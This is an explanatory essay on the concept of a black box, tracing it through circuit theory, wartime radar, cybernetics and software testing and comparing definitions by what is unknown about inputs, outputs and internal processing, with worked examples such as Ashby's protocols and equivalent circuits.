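# What counts as a black box: definitions by unknown inputs, outputs and internal processing

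## What is a black box, and where did the idea come from?

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs are known and whose internal processing is not. That is the standard definition, and people apply it to things as unlike one another as a transistor, an engine, the human brain and a government. It looks precise, but it does not say who has to do the knowing or how much ignorance is enough, and writers who fill those gaps differently end up with very different classes of object. On the loosest readings every physical thing is a black box. (The flight recorder of an aircraft, which is bright orange according to the encyclopedia entry *Black Box*, shares the name and is otherwise a separate subject.)

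The terms in the definition are easiest to understand through a small example. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, W. Ross Ashby (1956), a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, describes a child learning to open a door. The child moves the handle to make the latch move, but cannot see the mechanism that links them and has to learn by trying how one affects the other.

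Here the system is the handle, the latch and whatever lies between them. Its boundary is what separates it from everything else, roughly the surface of the door around the lock. An input is anything that acts on the system from outside, whether or not anyone sets or records it. The child's push on the handle is an input, and so is the cold that stiffens the grease, though the child pays no attention to it. An output is anything the system does that someone could observe from outside, such as the latch sliding back or the lock clicking. The internal processing is the steps and structure by which the system turns inputs into outputs. In a common lock, the handle turns a spindle, the spindle turns a small lever, and the lever pulls the latch back against a spring. The child is the observer, who watches from outside and tries to work out which inputs go with which outputs.

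The observer mostly decides what counts as an input, an output or internal processing. A locksmith with a broken spring might draw the boundary around the spring alone. The lever's pull, previously part of the internal processing, then becomes an input.

A white box, also called a "glass box" or "clear box", is a system whose internal structure is known or open to inspection. The lock is a white box to a locksmith who has taken it apart. A grey box is a system whose internal structure is partly known. The lock is a grey box to an older child who has unscrewed the handle and seen the spindle but has never seen the latch mechanism. Most people who investigate something are also dealing with a grey box.

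The child can learn a great deal without seeing inside. Pushing down far enough frees the latch, pushing up does nothing, and after a few dozen tries the child can predict what the door will do. Ashby's more elaborate example is a sealed device of alien origin, covered in switches and buttons. An experimenter presses a button and notes that the device hums at a higher pitch, or grows warmer, or that a dial moves. Ashby calls the timed record of input and output states the protocol, and he holds that everything the experimenter can learn about the device comes from analyzing that record. If a certain switch has always raised the pitch, the experimenter can expect it to do so again without knowing why.

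### From circuits to cybernetics

The habit of describing a thing by its terminals is older than the name. Vitold Belevitch, who wrote a short history of circuit theory in 1962, found an early instance in the work of Franz Breisig, who in 1921 treated an electrical network with two pairs of terminals purely through the equations that hold at those terminals. In present-day notation, write $V_1$ and $I_1$ for the voltage and current at one pair and $V_2$ and $I_2$ for those at the other. If the network is linear and has no power source of its own, then

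$$V_1 = Z_{11} I_1 + Z_{12} I_2$$
$$V_2 = Z_{21} I_1 + Z_{22} I_2$$

An engineer can find the four coefficients without opening the box. She leaves the second pair of terminals unconnected, so that $I_2 = 0$, and feeds a known current into the first pair. Then $V_1/I_1$ gives $Z_{11}$ and $V_2/I_1$ gives $Z_{21}$. Repeating the procedure from the other side gives the remaining two. The coefficients vary with frequency, so she has to measure them at every frequency that matters. She can then use them to calculate how the network will behave in any larger circuit. The equations contain no term for the number of coils inside or how they are wired.

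Wilhelm Cauer, a German mathematician and engineer, built a research programme on this way of thinking between 1926 and 1941. He studied circuits through their transfer functions, the rules that turn an input signal into an output signal, and asked which circuits would implement a given rule. Later writers called this black-box analysis and sometimes credited him with the term, but according to the essay *Black vs White Boxes*, he apparently did not use it in his published papers.

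The term seems to have caught on during the Second World War, among people building radar. The historian of science Peter Galison (2001) explains in *Pragmatism at War* why radar in particular led physicists to it. Accurate radar needed very short waves. Ordinary wires, capacitors and resistors were about as long as the waves, so they behaved like antennae and were useless. The replacements were hollow copper boxes, slits and cylinders. Physicists at first planned to solve the electric and magnetic fields inside each one from Maxwell's equations, as they had done for decades with simpler shapes. But the copper volumes were far more complicated than anything they had solved before, and the engineers kept changing them, producing new ones faster than physicists could solve them.

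Radio engineers already had a way around this. On paper, they replaced a loudspeaker with an "equivalent circuit", a simpler arrangement that related input to output just as the loudspeaker did, so they didn't have to calculate how its cardboard vibrates. The physicists slowly and somewhat reluctantly learned to do the same for microwaves. According to Galison, Julian Schwinger in the United States and Shin'ichiro Tomonaga in Japan then brought this approach back to particle physics, where they described particles at some distance from a collision and gave up trying to follow every detail of the collision itself.

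In an interview in Cabinet (2003), Galison dates the term "black box" to wartime radar work, where it meant a circuit that performed in a certain way without the user needing to understand it. Galison (1994), in *The Ontology of the Enemy*, traces its popularity to the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where amplifiers, receivers and filters sat in black-speckled cases. The original black boxes were therefore physical cases that somebody could open. The radar engineers worked without understanding the fields inside because learning about them took a lot of work and wasn't necessary to finish the job.

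During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, tried to build a device to predict where an enemy bomber would be a few seconds later, so that anti-aircraft shells could hit it there. This meant partly predicting the pilot, whose internal workings he could not inspect. Wiener proposed to characterise the pilot statistically, from the record of how he had flown so far. In a letter of June 1942 that Galison quotes, Wiener attributed this approach to communication engineering, where engineers specify what an instrument does between four terminals before asking what is inside it. According to Galison, the predictor, together with the ideas of feedback and the black box, later became Wiener's model for understanding the universe in general.

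The cyberneticians of the 1950s and 1960s spread the idea to other sciences. *Building the Black Box* (Petrick, 2020) traces this history through their private papers and books. The psychologist Edwin Boring had already written to Wiener in 1944 about the brain as "a mysterious box with binding posts and knobs on it". When Wiener visited the Burden Neurological Institute in England in January 1951, Ashby recorded in his journal Wiener's description of "the problem of the black box", which was to feed an input into a box with unknown contents, observe the output, and deduce a machine that would perform equivalently.

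Five years later Ashby gave the subject a full chapter. He traces the problem to electrical engineering and mentions a literal case in which a secret, sealed bomb-sight had gone wrong and someone had to decide, without opening it, whether to repair or scrap it. He then discusses very large boxes and boxes that the observer can only partly observe, and goes as far as saying that all real objects are black boxes. *Building the Observer into the System* (Fields, 2014) starts from this idea. The preface to Ashby's book describes Black Box theory more mildly, as dealing with the case in which "not all of [the system] is accessible to direct observation". This is looser than the standard definition, because it includes a system with one hidden part and ninety-nine visible ones, which most people would call a grey box.

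The usual source for the contrast with white boxes is the second edition of Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948), which appeared in 1961 with a new preface. In it a footnote by Norbert Wiener calls both terms figurative and "of not very well determined usage", and then says how he will use them himself. A black box is a piece of apparatus, such as a network with two input and two output terminals, that performs a definite operation on the present and past of the input voltage. In symbols, if $x(s)$ is the input at time $s$ and $y(t)$ the output at time $t$, then

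$$y(t) = F(\{x(s) : s \le t\})$$

where $F$ is the operation. The past has to be in there because many boxes have a memory. A push-button lamp goes on at one press and off at the next, though the two presses are identical, and an observer who looked only at the present input would find no rule at all.

Wiener then adds that we "do not necessarily have any information" about the structure that carries out the operation. The standard definition requires ignorance of the inside, but Wiener's "necessarily" only allows for it, so an engineer who knew the wiring could still treat the network as a black box. He also defines a white box more narrowly than is usual today, as a network that we have built to a definite plan to secure an input-output relation fixed beforehand. A frog's heart that an anatomist has dissected and fully described would be a white box in the current sense but not in Wiener's,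 since nobody built it. His definition suits cyberneticians' use of white boxes, which, as Petrick notes, was to replicate black ones by finding out what the unknown thing does and then constructing a known thing that does the same.

Petrick links the different meanings of "black box" to the different sciences that gathered under the name of cybernetics, each with its own aims. This seems right, since a radar engineer, a neurologist and an anti-aircraft gunner do not need the term to mean the same thing. It also explains why historical sources contain no single correct definition.

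### Five definitions from a comment thread

Decades later, a reader of Eliezer Yudkowsky's online essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) tried to sort out the meanings of "black box". The essay is about how much one would have to specify to make a wish safe. Yudkowsky imagines an "Outcome Pump", a device with a tiny time machine inside that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs. Its owner, who uses a wheelchair, has a mother trapped in a burning building and sets the device to get her as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. The owner knew the input, and knew in principle how the device worked, but did not foresee the output.

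The phrase "black box" appears in the comments below the essay but not in the essay itself. One commenter wrote that most objects, man-made or not, are ultimately black boxes. Another reader saw the point but asked what the phrase meant, in a reply containing four questions.

Two of the questions are whether a black box's input and output must be fully known, or fully observable. The commenter's example is a population of neurons. An experimenter can stimulate the cells but cannot be sure of knowing every other signal that reaches them, and the instruments may miss part of what the cells send out.

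The commenter then asks whether a system becomes a black box just because its user does not understand it. If so, some black boxes would be absolute, such as the human mind, about which complete information is not available. Others would be relative, such as a car or TCP/IP (the rules computers use to pass data across the internet), which are obscure only to the current user. This leaves the question of how much understanding it takes before something stops being a black box.

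Depending on the answers, the commenter says, "black box" comes to mean one of five things. In paraphrase:

1. Any identifiable part with known input and output, where understanding of the working in between is missing.
2. Any identifiable part where understanding of the input, the output or the processing is missing, or of more than one of these.
3. Any part where understanding is incomplete, presuming access to all the information.
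4. Anything that the user does not understand at the time.
5. Anything that the user does not *fully* understand at the time.

Definition 1 is the standard definition in slightly different words. The condition attached to definition 3 most likely means that the gap in understanding remains even for someone who has all the information there is, which would fit the earlier remark about absolute black boxes. On that reading, a driver's failure to understand the engine does not count, because the people who designed the engine could explain it. Definitions 4 and 5 drop the word "part", so they do not require anyone to first mark off a system from its surroundings.

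Some of the definitions contain others. Whatever meets definition 1 also meets definition 2, since a gap in the processing is one of the gaps that definition 2 allows. Whatever meets definition 4 also meets definition 5, because a user who does not understand a thing certainly does not fully understand it. The reverse does not hold. A locksmith who can strip and rebuild a lock, but could not explain why a steel spring returns to its shape, has a black box under definition 5 and not under definition 4. The commenter saw where this was heading, warned that the later definitions would soon take in everything on earth, and asked how one could use the word to most profit. (One reply proposed doing without it.)

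The definitions vary in three ways: in what is unknown, to whom, and how completely.

| Definition | What is unknown | To whom | How completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The processing only | Left open | Left open |
| 2 | Input, output or processing | Left open | Left open |
| 3 | Anything about the part | Anyone, even with all the information | Any gap is enough |
| 4 | Anything about the thing | The user, at the time | Left open |
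| 5 | Anything about the thing | The user, at the time | Any gap is enough |

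## Do the inputs and outputs have to be known?

Definition 1 requires the inputs and outputs to be known, and definition 2 does not. This difference matters for the commenter's population of neurons, because the experimenter misses some of the signals the cells receive from other cells and some of the signals they send. Taken strictly, definition 1 excludes the neurons, even though they are among the best examples of a black box.

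### Choosing what to record

Taken that strictly, definition 1 excludes everything else as well, because nobody has a complete list of any real system's possible inputs and outputs. Ashby points out that the number of each is indefinitely large. A child can push a door handle, but someone could also heat the lock, magnetise it or pour water into it, and the lock might expand, attract a pin or rust.

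The experimenter decides, at least provisionally, which inputs to use and which outputs to watch. Ashby compares him to a ship's engineer sitting in front of a row of levers, which are the chosen inputs, and a row of dials, which are the chosen outputs. In this picture, an input is known if the experimenter can read the position of its lever, and an output is known if he can read its dial. Other things may still act on the box, but he does not track them.

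For the same reason, Ashby defines a system as a list of variables and not as an object. A pendulum has a length and a position, but it also has a temperature, an electrical conductivity, a crystalline structure, a film of moisture and some bacteria on it, and nobody has ever tried to study all of these together. Two people can also choose different lists for the same object and reach different conclusions about it. For example, an insulator in a radio set joins two parts firmly if the observer is pushing and pulling them, but does not join them at all if the observer is passing a current.

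So the neurons meet definition 1 if "known" means known for the chosen set of inputs and outputs. That set includes the stimulus and the recorded response but not the signals from other cells. This reading makes the definition usable but also rather easy to satisfy, since an experimenter could choose one switch and one lamp and declare the inputs and outputs known. There has to be a way to tell whether the set leaves out something that matters.

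### How a hidden input shows up

Ashby's test is that the same recorded state should always have the same sequel. He illustrates it with a made-up protocol for a box with two input states, α and β, and four output states, f, g, h and j. The protocol covers seventeen moments and therefore sixteen steps from one moment to the next. The experimenter sorts the steps by where they started and writes down which output came next:

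| Input | After f | After g | After h | After j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | f, f, f | j | j, j, j | f, f |
| β | h, h, h | Never observed | h, h | f, f |

The letters within each cell agree, so the experimenter can predict the next output from the present input and output. Mathematicians call this behaviour single-valued. If one of the three steps in the top left cell had led to h, that cell would hold two different letters, and the prediction would sometimes fail. The most likely explanation would be that something missing from the list had affected the output.

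A pendulum fails the test in this way. Ashby takes one 40 cm long, pulls it 30° to one side, lets it go and notes its position every quarter of a second. It goes from 30° to 10° and then to −24°, which is 24° on the other side. To check the second step, he releases the pendulum from 10°, and a quarter of a second later it is at 3°. So the same position, 10°, was followed by −24° the first time and by 3° the second.

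The problem is that the list contains only the angle. The bob was already moving fast when it passed 10° in the original swing, but it started from rest in the check. Adding the bob's mass to the list does not help, but once the angular velocity is added, the same state is always followed by the same motion.

Velocity is part of the pendulum's behaviour, so the experimenter had overlooked an output. In Ashby's next example, laboratory rats, the overlooked variable was an input. The behaviour of rats on controlled diets was not single-valued until the biochemist Gowland Hopkins discovered the importance of vitamins. Two diets could be recorded as identical but have different effects because their vitamin content differed. Most such discoveries are smaller. A chemist may get irregular results until she takes traces of chloride into account, or until somebody tightens a loose screw.

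Sometimes no list lets the experimenter predict each step. The experimenter can then look for regularity in the averages instead. Nobody can predict the next colour on a roulette wheel, but the probability of red stays at about a half, and Ashby accepts that probability as the variable. If the unrecorded signals vary from trial to trial, the experimenter with the neurons can probably hope only for a similar regularity.

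If the test fails, the list is not enough for exact prediction. The failure does not show whether the missing item is an input, an output or something inside the box, or whether the box is partly random. Ashby acknowledges that the demand for single-valued behaviour comes from scientists rather than from nature. He says we can claim that every determinate system behaves this way because science "refuses to study the other types".

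A pass is weaker evidence. In the table above, the step from g under α occurred only once, so there was no other observation to compare it with. No cell contains g, so neither input, in any state the experimenter has tried, will return the box to g to repeat the step. More seriously, the test cannot detect a hidden input that stays constant. If every rat in a laboratory had eaten the same vitamin-rich feed, the results would have been regular, and the experimenter might have learned of the vitamin only when the supplier changed the recipe. Anyone who claims to know a box's inputs is therefore assuming that everything else will stay roughly the same.

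### Hidden variables that look like memory

The missing variable can also be inside the box. Ashby describes a box with two interacting parts, A and Z, and one input, I, which acts on both. Part A shows behaviour B only when I is at α and Z is at y. Part Z is at y only if I was at another value, µ, one step earlier.

One observer can see both parts and reports that B appears whenever the input is at α and Z is at y, without needing to mention the past. A colleague can see the input and part A but not part Z. She finds that α is sometimes followed by B and sometimes not, so the box fails the test on her list of variables. If she looks one step further back, she finds that B appears whenever the input has been at µ and then at α, and at no other time. She concludes that the box has a memory, while the first observer says it has none. Ashby doesn't side with either, because they are talking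 about different lists of variables.

His more everyday example is a friend's dog that runs to a corner and cringes when a car goes past. A visitor cannot explain this until the friend says that a car ran the dog over six months ago. The visitor cannot see what the accident changed in the dog's brain, but knowing about the accident is enough to explain the behaviour. The push-button lamp, which goes on at one press and off at the next, is a simpler example. Someone who can see the position of the switch inside can predict what the next press will do without knowing about the last one. Similarly, an experimenter who cannot measure the pendulum's velocity can use its previous position instead, since a pendulum that was at 30° and is now at 10° will go on to −24°.

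Ashby concludes that memory is a relation between a system and an observer rather than a wholly objective property of the system. This is easy to overstate, because the magnetic tape in his example of a calculator is magnetised one way or the other whether or not anybody looks at it. Only the need to refer to the past to predict what the calculator will do depends on the observer.

The same reasoning gives a rough test of where a missing variable lies. Looking back helped the second observer because the present state of Z depended on an input that she had recorded. If Z had depended on some other signal, the history of I would not have helped her. So the experimenter with the irregular neurons can add past stimuli to the list. If the irregularity goes away, the missing variable was probably part of the internal processing, and the neurons fit definition 1 quite well. If it remains however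 far back the experimenter looks, an outside input is missing or chance is involved. The test can fail, because an unrecorded input with a steady rhythm could also be predictable from the record, and the relevant event may have happened before the record began.

### The eight combinations

Suppose "known" always means known for a chosen set of variables. Input, output and processing can each be known or unknown, which gives eight combinations.

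| Input | Output | Processing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Known | Known | A lock that a locksmith has taken apart, rebuilt and is now testing |
| Known | Known | Unknown | A sealed bomb-sight on a test bench |
| Known | Unknown | Known | A pendulum of known length, released from a known angle behind a screen |
| Unknown | Known | Known | A spring scale that reads 2 kg, with its load out of sight |
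| Known | Unknown | Unknown | A new drug, taken by a patient who never reports back |
| Unknown | Known | Unknown | An old tower swaying in a wind that nobody measures |
| Unknown | Unknown | Known | A lock of a familiar make on a door that nobody is watching |
| Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | A device of alien origin that nobody has yet touched or observed |

Under definition 1, only the bomb-sight is a black box. Under definition 2, everything in the table is a black box except the lock on the locksmith's bench.

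Definition 2 surely goes too far here. The locksmith completely understands the lock on the unwatched door, and the workings of the pendulum and the spring scale are also known. All three are white boxes in the ordinary sense, yet definition 2 makes them black boxes too. Under this definition, the scale becomes a black box when somebody puts a lid over the pan, even though its spring is no harder to understand than before.

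Definition 1 has an awkward result of its own. An engineer who knows neither the wind on the tower nor the stiffness of its masonry knows less than the person testing the bomb-sight, yet the bomb-sight is a black box and the tower is not. A system can therefore stop being a black box because the observer loses the record of its inputs.

Some writers avoid both results by leaving inputs and outputs out of the definition. Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, report the usual definition of a black box as something whose inner mechanisms are unknown to the investigator or observer. That would include the bomb-sight, the drug, the tower and the alien device, and exclude the four things whose workings are understood. The same writers add that opacity also arises when somebody knows the input data only partly or not at all, which brings back part of what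 definition 2 was trying to include. It may be better to give ignorance of the inputs its own name, because an observer who lacks a record of the inputs needs an instrument to record them, while one who has the record but cannot explain it needs a theory.

The table also shows which questions an observer can hope to answer. The physicist and philosopher Mario Bunge (1963), in *A General Black Box Theory*, proposed a mathematical theory meant to apply to any system, physical, biological or social, that deals with its surroundings through inputs and outputs. He called the theory superficial, since it is not concerned with the structure of the box or with the nature of what goes in and comes out. Within it he distinguished three problems:

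- **Prediction:** given the input and the properties of the box, find the output. This is the problem of the pendulum behind the screen.
- **Inverse prediction:** given the output and the properties of the box, find the input. This is the problem of the covered scale.
- **Explanation:** given inputs and outputs, find what kind of box could have produced them. This is the problem of the bomb-sight.

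In each of these, one thing is unknown and the observer works it out from the other two. The simplest possible box shows how. Let $u$ be the input, $y$ the output, and $g$ a fixed number by which the box multiplies whatever goes in:

$$y = g \cdot u$$

If $g$ is 1, the box passes its input on unchanged. If $g$ is between 0 and 1, the box damps the input, and if $g$ is greater than 1, the box amplifies it. Bunge works through a transmitting, a damping and an amplifying box in a more general form. An observer who knows that $u = 3$ and $g = 4$ can predict that $y = 12$, one who knows that $y = 12$ and $g = 4$ can work back to $u = 3$, and one who knows that $u = 3$ and $y = 12$ can conclude that $g = 4$.

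Real boxes are less obliging, and inverse prediction and explanation suffer most. If a box squares its input, an output of 9 could have come from 3 or from −3, so even complete knowledge of the processing and the output does not settle the input. Explanation depends on an assumption that is easy to miss. The conclusion that $g = 4$ holds only if the box multiplies. A box that adds 9 also turns 3 into 12, and the observer needs a further reading to tell them apart: an input of 5 would give 20 from the multiplying box and 14 from the adding one. (Boxes that agree on every reading may still differ inside.)

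The tower is harder because both $u$ and $g$ are unknown. If the observer has only $y = 12$, then $u$ and $g$ could be 3 and 4, 2 and 6, 24 and one half, or any other pair whose product is 12. Further readings do not settle the values, because each one adds a new unknown input. If the next two outputs are 20 and 8, the inputs may have been 3, 5 and 2 with $g = 4$, or 6, 10 and 4 with $g = 2$.

As long as $g$ is fixed and not zero, the observer can still learn the ratios between the inputs, though not their sizes. In both solutions, and in every other one, the second input is five thirds of the first.

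### Identifying a box without its inputs

Engineers often face the tower's problem. In blind system identification, they try to work out both the input and the system from the output alone. According to *Blind Identification of ARX Models with Piecewise Constant Inputs* (2013), this is also called blind deconvolution when the system is linear and does not change over time. Buildings and bridges are a standard case because, as *Blind Identification of State-Space Models in Physical Coordinates* (2021) notes, engineers usually cannot measure the force acting on a structure.

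No method can extract from $y = 12$ what is not there. The methods work by adding an assumption about what the inputs were like. One option is to assume that the input changed only now and then. Imagine a room with a thermometer that takes a reading every minute and a heater whose setting can change only on the hour. In a day there are 1,440 readings but only 24 unknown settings, so the observer is no longer a step behind. *Blind system identification using kernel-based methods* (2014) puts this kind of assumption into a general form,

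$$u = Hx$$

where $u$ is the whole list of inputs, $x$ is a list of unknown numbers that is usually much shorter, and $H$ is a known table that says how to build the one from the other. For the heater, $x$ would be the 24 settings and $H$ would copy each of them into sixty consecutive minutes.

Another option is to assume that the input was nearly always zero. Poe, Tadipatri and colleagues (2026), in *BLISS*, study systems in which the next state depends on the present state and on an unknown input, and in which the observer can measure the state completely. With a single variable, their equation becomes

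$$x_{k+1} = a\,x_k + b\,u_k$$

where $x_k$ is the state at step $k$, $u_k$ is the input, and $a$ and $b$ are fixed numbers. Suppose the observer records 16, 8, 4, 2, 7, 3.5 and 1.75. The obvious reading is that the state halves at every step, so $a = \tfrac{1}{2}$, and that something pushed it up by 6 at the step where it should have fallen to 1 and rose to 7 instead. The figures alone do not require this. Perhaps $a = 1$, the state would stay put if left alone, and some outside influence moved it by −8, −4, −2, 5, −3.5 and −1.75. But that story needs an input at every step, and the other needs only one. If inputs are rare, the halving story is much the better guess.

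Poe and colleagues turn this into a criterion that a computer can apply. With one variable, the computer chooses the $a$ for which the amounts attributed to the inputs have the smallest total, ignoring signs. That total is 6 if the state halves and just over 24 if it stays the same. They prove that, under a condition on how varied the states and inputs are, the method recovers $a$ exactly. It recovers $b$ and the inputs only up to scale and, if there are several inputs, up to the order in which they are listed. In the example, the observer knows that $b \cdot u = 6$ at one step but cannot tell whether $b$ is 2 and $u$ is 3 or the other way round. The same limit applied to $y = g \cdot u$. In their experiments, recovery switched sharply from failure to success, and it improved on average with longer records and rarer inputs.

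They describe the theory of identification as mature when the inputs are known, but poorly understood when they are unknown, except in restrictive settings. So it matters whether an observer knows the inputs, but the engineer with the swaying tower can still learn about its structure if she assumes something about the wind. If her assumption is wrong, her answer may be wrong too, and the record of the swaying may not show the error.

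### Unmeasured and unpredicted outputs

An output can be unknown because nobody has measured it or because nobody predicted it, and the commenter's questions concern only the first case. The instruments record only part of what the neurons send out, and better instruments would record more. A computer program, by contrast, can display an output on the screen that nobody predicted.

This can happen even when the program is short and its author understands every line. Take a program that starts from a whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. It takes 10 steps from 26 but 111 steps from 27, climbing as high as 9,232 on the way. Nothing in the program is hidden, and anyone could check each step by hand. Most people who write it are still surprised, because they understand each step without having worked through all of them. The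 owner of the Outcome Pump similarly saw the result clearly but had not predicted it.

Definition 1 makes sense only if a "known" output is a measured one. Somebody testing a sealed bomb-sight sets the controls to find out what it will do. If "known" meant "predicted", the tester would need the answer before calling the bomb-sight a black box. The choice between the two senses also makes a large difference under definition 2. If an unpredicted output is enough, every program is a black box until somebody runs it, and so is a long multiplication until somebody works it out. The program stops being a black box once the answer appears, even though its author may understand it no better.

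## What does it mean for the internal processing to be unknown?

Definition 1 also requires the internal processing to be unknown, and people use "unknown" in at least three ways. They may mean that the observer is disregarding the inside, as a programmer does when she tests her own code without looking at it. They may mean that the observer has no way of inspecting the inside, like somebody testing the sealed bomb-sight who would like to look but can't. Or they may mean that the observed behaviour does not determine what is inside, so an engineer who has measured everything at the terminals of a box may still be unable to say which of two circuits it contains.

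### Disregarding the inside

Bunge's general theory of black boxes disregards their internal structure. He treated the black box as a fiction that stands for a whole class of concrete systems, which does not require anyone to be ignorant of how those systems work. In *Phenomenological Theories*, he compares theories of this kind to boxes with dials on the outside. The dials stand for observable properties, such as the direction in which a visible body is moving, and the pieces inside stand for hypothetical properties, such as atomic weight.

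Thermodynamics is an example of a theory that leaves out internal processing. If someone heats a sealed can of air from 300 to 360 kelvin (about 27 to 87 °C), the pressure rises by a fifth, and the calculation needs only the two temperatures. A physicist who knows a lot about the molecules in the can will get the same answer without mentioning them. Admirers of such theories have praised them for avoiding doubtful entities such as atoms or the will, though few physicists would now doubt that atoms exist.

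Engineers often use the term in a similar way. *Closed box*, a reference page from the engineering association IEEE, defines a black box as a system described entirely by its inputs, its outputs and the observable relationship between them. The inside is either unknown to the observer or deliberately treated as unavailable. Not knowing the inside is therefore enough to make a system a black box, but not necessary, much as in Wiener's footnote. IEEE calls this view "a deliberate abstraction rather than an admission of ignorance".

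In software, the abstraction lets programmers use a module, one part of a larger program, without reading its code. They rely on its contract, which specifies what the module does for the rest of the program. If the contract is to put a list of names in alphabetical order, the module's author can later replace the sorting method without breaking other programmers' work. Engineers can even agree on the contract before anyone has written the module, when there is no internal processing to know about yet.

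Similarly, a black-box tester derives her tests from the specification, which states what the program should do, even if she can read the code. Suppose a shop's program calculates postage. According to the specification, parcels up to 2 kg cost £4, heavier parcels up to 10 kg cost £9, and the program should reject anything above that. The tester tries weights of 2 kg and 2.01 kg, then 10 kg and 10.01 kg, because programmers often make mistakes at the boundaries.

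If the programmer forgot the upper limit, testing the 10.01 kg parcel reveals the mistake. Somebody checking the code line by line could miss it, because no line is there to show that the rule was left out. The programmer may also have left in a line that sets the price to zero for any customer called "Test". A tester working from the specification would have no reason to try that name, but anyone reading the code would probably notice the line. IEEE makes both points in general terms and treats the two kinds of test as complementary.

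Bruno Latour, a French sociologist of science, described how people can ignore internal processing without choosing to. He used the term "blackboxing" for the way scientific and technical work becomes invisible through its own success. While a machine runs well, people need to think only about what goes in and what comes out. Lift passengers, for example, press 5 and get out at the fifth floor. If the lift stops between floors, they start to think about the motor, the cable and the firm responsible for maintaining them. Latour applied the same idea to settled facts, which scientists use without going back over the work that established them.

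He concluded that science and technology become more opaque as they succeed, which he admitted sounds paradoxical. The paradox mostly disappears once we distinguish disregard from ignorance. Passengers have no reason to think about the motor of a lift that never breaks down, but the mechanic understands it as well as before. Disregard may still eventually become ignorance, for example if the last mechanic who knows an old lift retires and nobody has asked her how it works.

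A definition by disregard describes how someone treats a system rather than the system itself. Under this definition, the postage program is a black box while the tester works from the specification and becomes a white box when she starts reading the code, though the program has not changed. If she wrote the program, she may already know every line, and the standard definition would then not count it as a black box for her. It is clearer to say that she is running a black-box test than that the program is a black box.

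The system makes some difference, because the internals of some systems are much safer to ignore than those of others. Suppose a module that sorts names has always left two people called Smith in the order in which they arrived. Another programmer relies on this behavior, although it isn't part of the module's contract. When the module's author replaces the sorting method, the Smiths change places and the other program breaks. Good design can reduce such accidents, so "safe to treat as a black box" describes something about the module. But a module with a clear contract and readable code can be safe to treat as a black box without its internal processing being unknown.

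### Closed to inspection

The person testing the bomb-sight has to judge its contents from outside. Ashby remarks that most experimenters regard a casing as a nuisance because it delays them in finding out what is in the box. He asks them to accept it, at least for a time, because he also wants to know which properties of the contents they can discover from outside and which are "fundamentally not discoverable".

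People leave a box shut for different reasons. The bomb-sight is secret. A telephone engineer may be looking for a fault in a mass of working machinery that nobody wants to dismantle without good reason. A clinician whose patient has aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, can give tests and listen to the replies but has to infer the damaged mechanism. In each case, somebody could physically open the box, but a rule or the likely harm or disruption prevents it.

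Fields defines a black box entirely by this lack of access, as a system about which no observer can have any information, apart from hypotheses, beyond a finite list of observed inputs and outputs. Observers may build many models of the inside, and some may predict very well, but the system remains a black box because modeling the inside is not the same as observing it.

Ashby's protocol is a list of this kind. Ashby deduces that, for a given choice of inputs and outputs, an experimenter can learn whatever he can get by re-coding the protocol, "all that, and nothing more".

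Re-coding means rearranging the record without adding to it, for instance by sorting or counting the entries. The table of f, g, h and j is an example. Ashby calls the compact version of such a table, with one entry in each cell, the canonical representation of the box. If the box has several dials, the experimenter can also use the record to work out which dials affect which others.

The experimenter gets this far without what Ashby calls "borrowed" knowledge, and if the record contradicts his expectations, he goes by the record. He doesn't need skill at the start either. He knows nothing about the box that would favour one way of setting the switches over another, so he might as well choose the settings by throwing dice.

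This is a rather artificial starting point, and Ashby admits that with earthly machinery the experimenter has often met similar boxes before. An engineer who hears a box ticking once a second will guess that it contains clockwork. She may well be right, but her guess depends on what she or others have found inside clocks they opened. A loudspeaker playing a recording of a clock inside the box would produce the same ticks.

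### Two circuits with the same voltage

If two boxes produce the same protocol, we cannot tell them apart by re-coding it. For example, suppose one sealed box contains a 10-volt source in series with a 5-ohm resistor, and another contains a steady 2-amp source in parallel with a 5-ohm resistor. Suppose also that both sources are ideal, so all the heat in each box comes from its resistor.

An engineer connects a resistance of $R$ ohms, the load, across the terminals of each box and measures the voltage $V$ there. The load is the input and the voltage is the output. In the box with the voltage source, the current passes through the internal resistor and then the load, so it equals $10/(R+5)$ amps. Multiplying by $R$ gives the voltage across the load:

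$$V = \frac{10R}{R+5}$$

In the box with the current source, the 2 amps divide between the internal resistor and the load. Two resistances side by side act like a single resistance of $5R/(R+5)$ ohms, so

$$V = 2 \cdot \frac{5R}{R+5} = \frac{10R}{R+5}$$

The two formulas are the same, so the engineer will read the same voltage on both boxes whatever load she connects. The current through the load will also be the same, so measuring it does not help. Two systems are behaviourally equivalent if no test on the chosen inputs and outputs can tell them apart, as is the case for these boxes when the inputs are loads and the outputs are voltages.

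The two boxes are not equivalent if the engineer also measures heat. A resistor produces heat at a rate equal to the square of the current through it times its resistance, which is also the square of the voltage across it divided by its resistance. The voltage-source box therefore produces $500/(R+5)^2$ watts, and the current-source box produces $20R^2/(R+5)^2$ watts.

| Load | Voltage at the terminals of either box | Heat in the voltage-source box | Heat in the current-source box |
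|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ohms (terminals joined by a wire) | 0 V | 20 W | 0 W |
| 5 ohms | 5 V | 5 W | 5 W |
| 15 ohms | 7.5 V | 1.25 W | 11.25 W |
| None (terminals open) | 10 V | 0 W | 20 W |

With open terminals, no current flows in the voltage-source box, so it stays cold. In the current-source box, the full 2 amps flow through the internal resistor and warm the case. To tell the boxes apart by their heat, the engineer has to choose a suitable load, because with a 5-ohm load both produce the same amount.

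Robin Milner, a British computer scientist, gave an example where the extra output is less obvious than heat. On one machine, pressing button a always unlocks both b and c, while on another it sometimes unlocks only c. Both allow a then b and a then c, so their lists of possible sequences are the same. An experimenter who also records which buttons won't move when pressed should eventually notice the difference.

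The circuits also show that someone can know the internal processing of a closed box. Suppose the manufacturer guarantees that a sealed box contains one of the two circuits. An engineer leaves the terminals open, finds that the case is warm, and concludes that the box contains the current source. A technician who soldered the other circuit together also knows what is inside it, although he could not have learned this from voltage readings alone.

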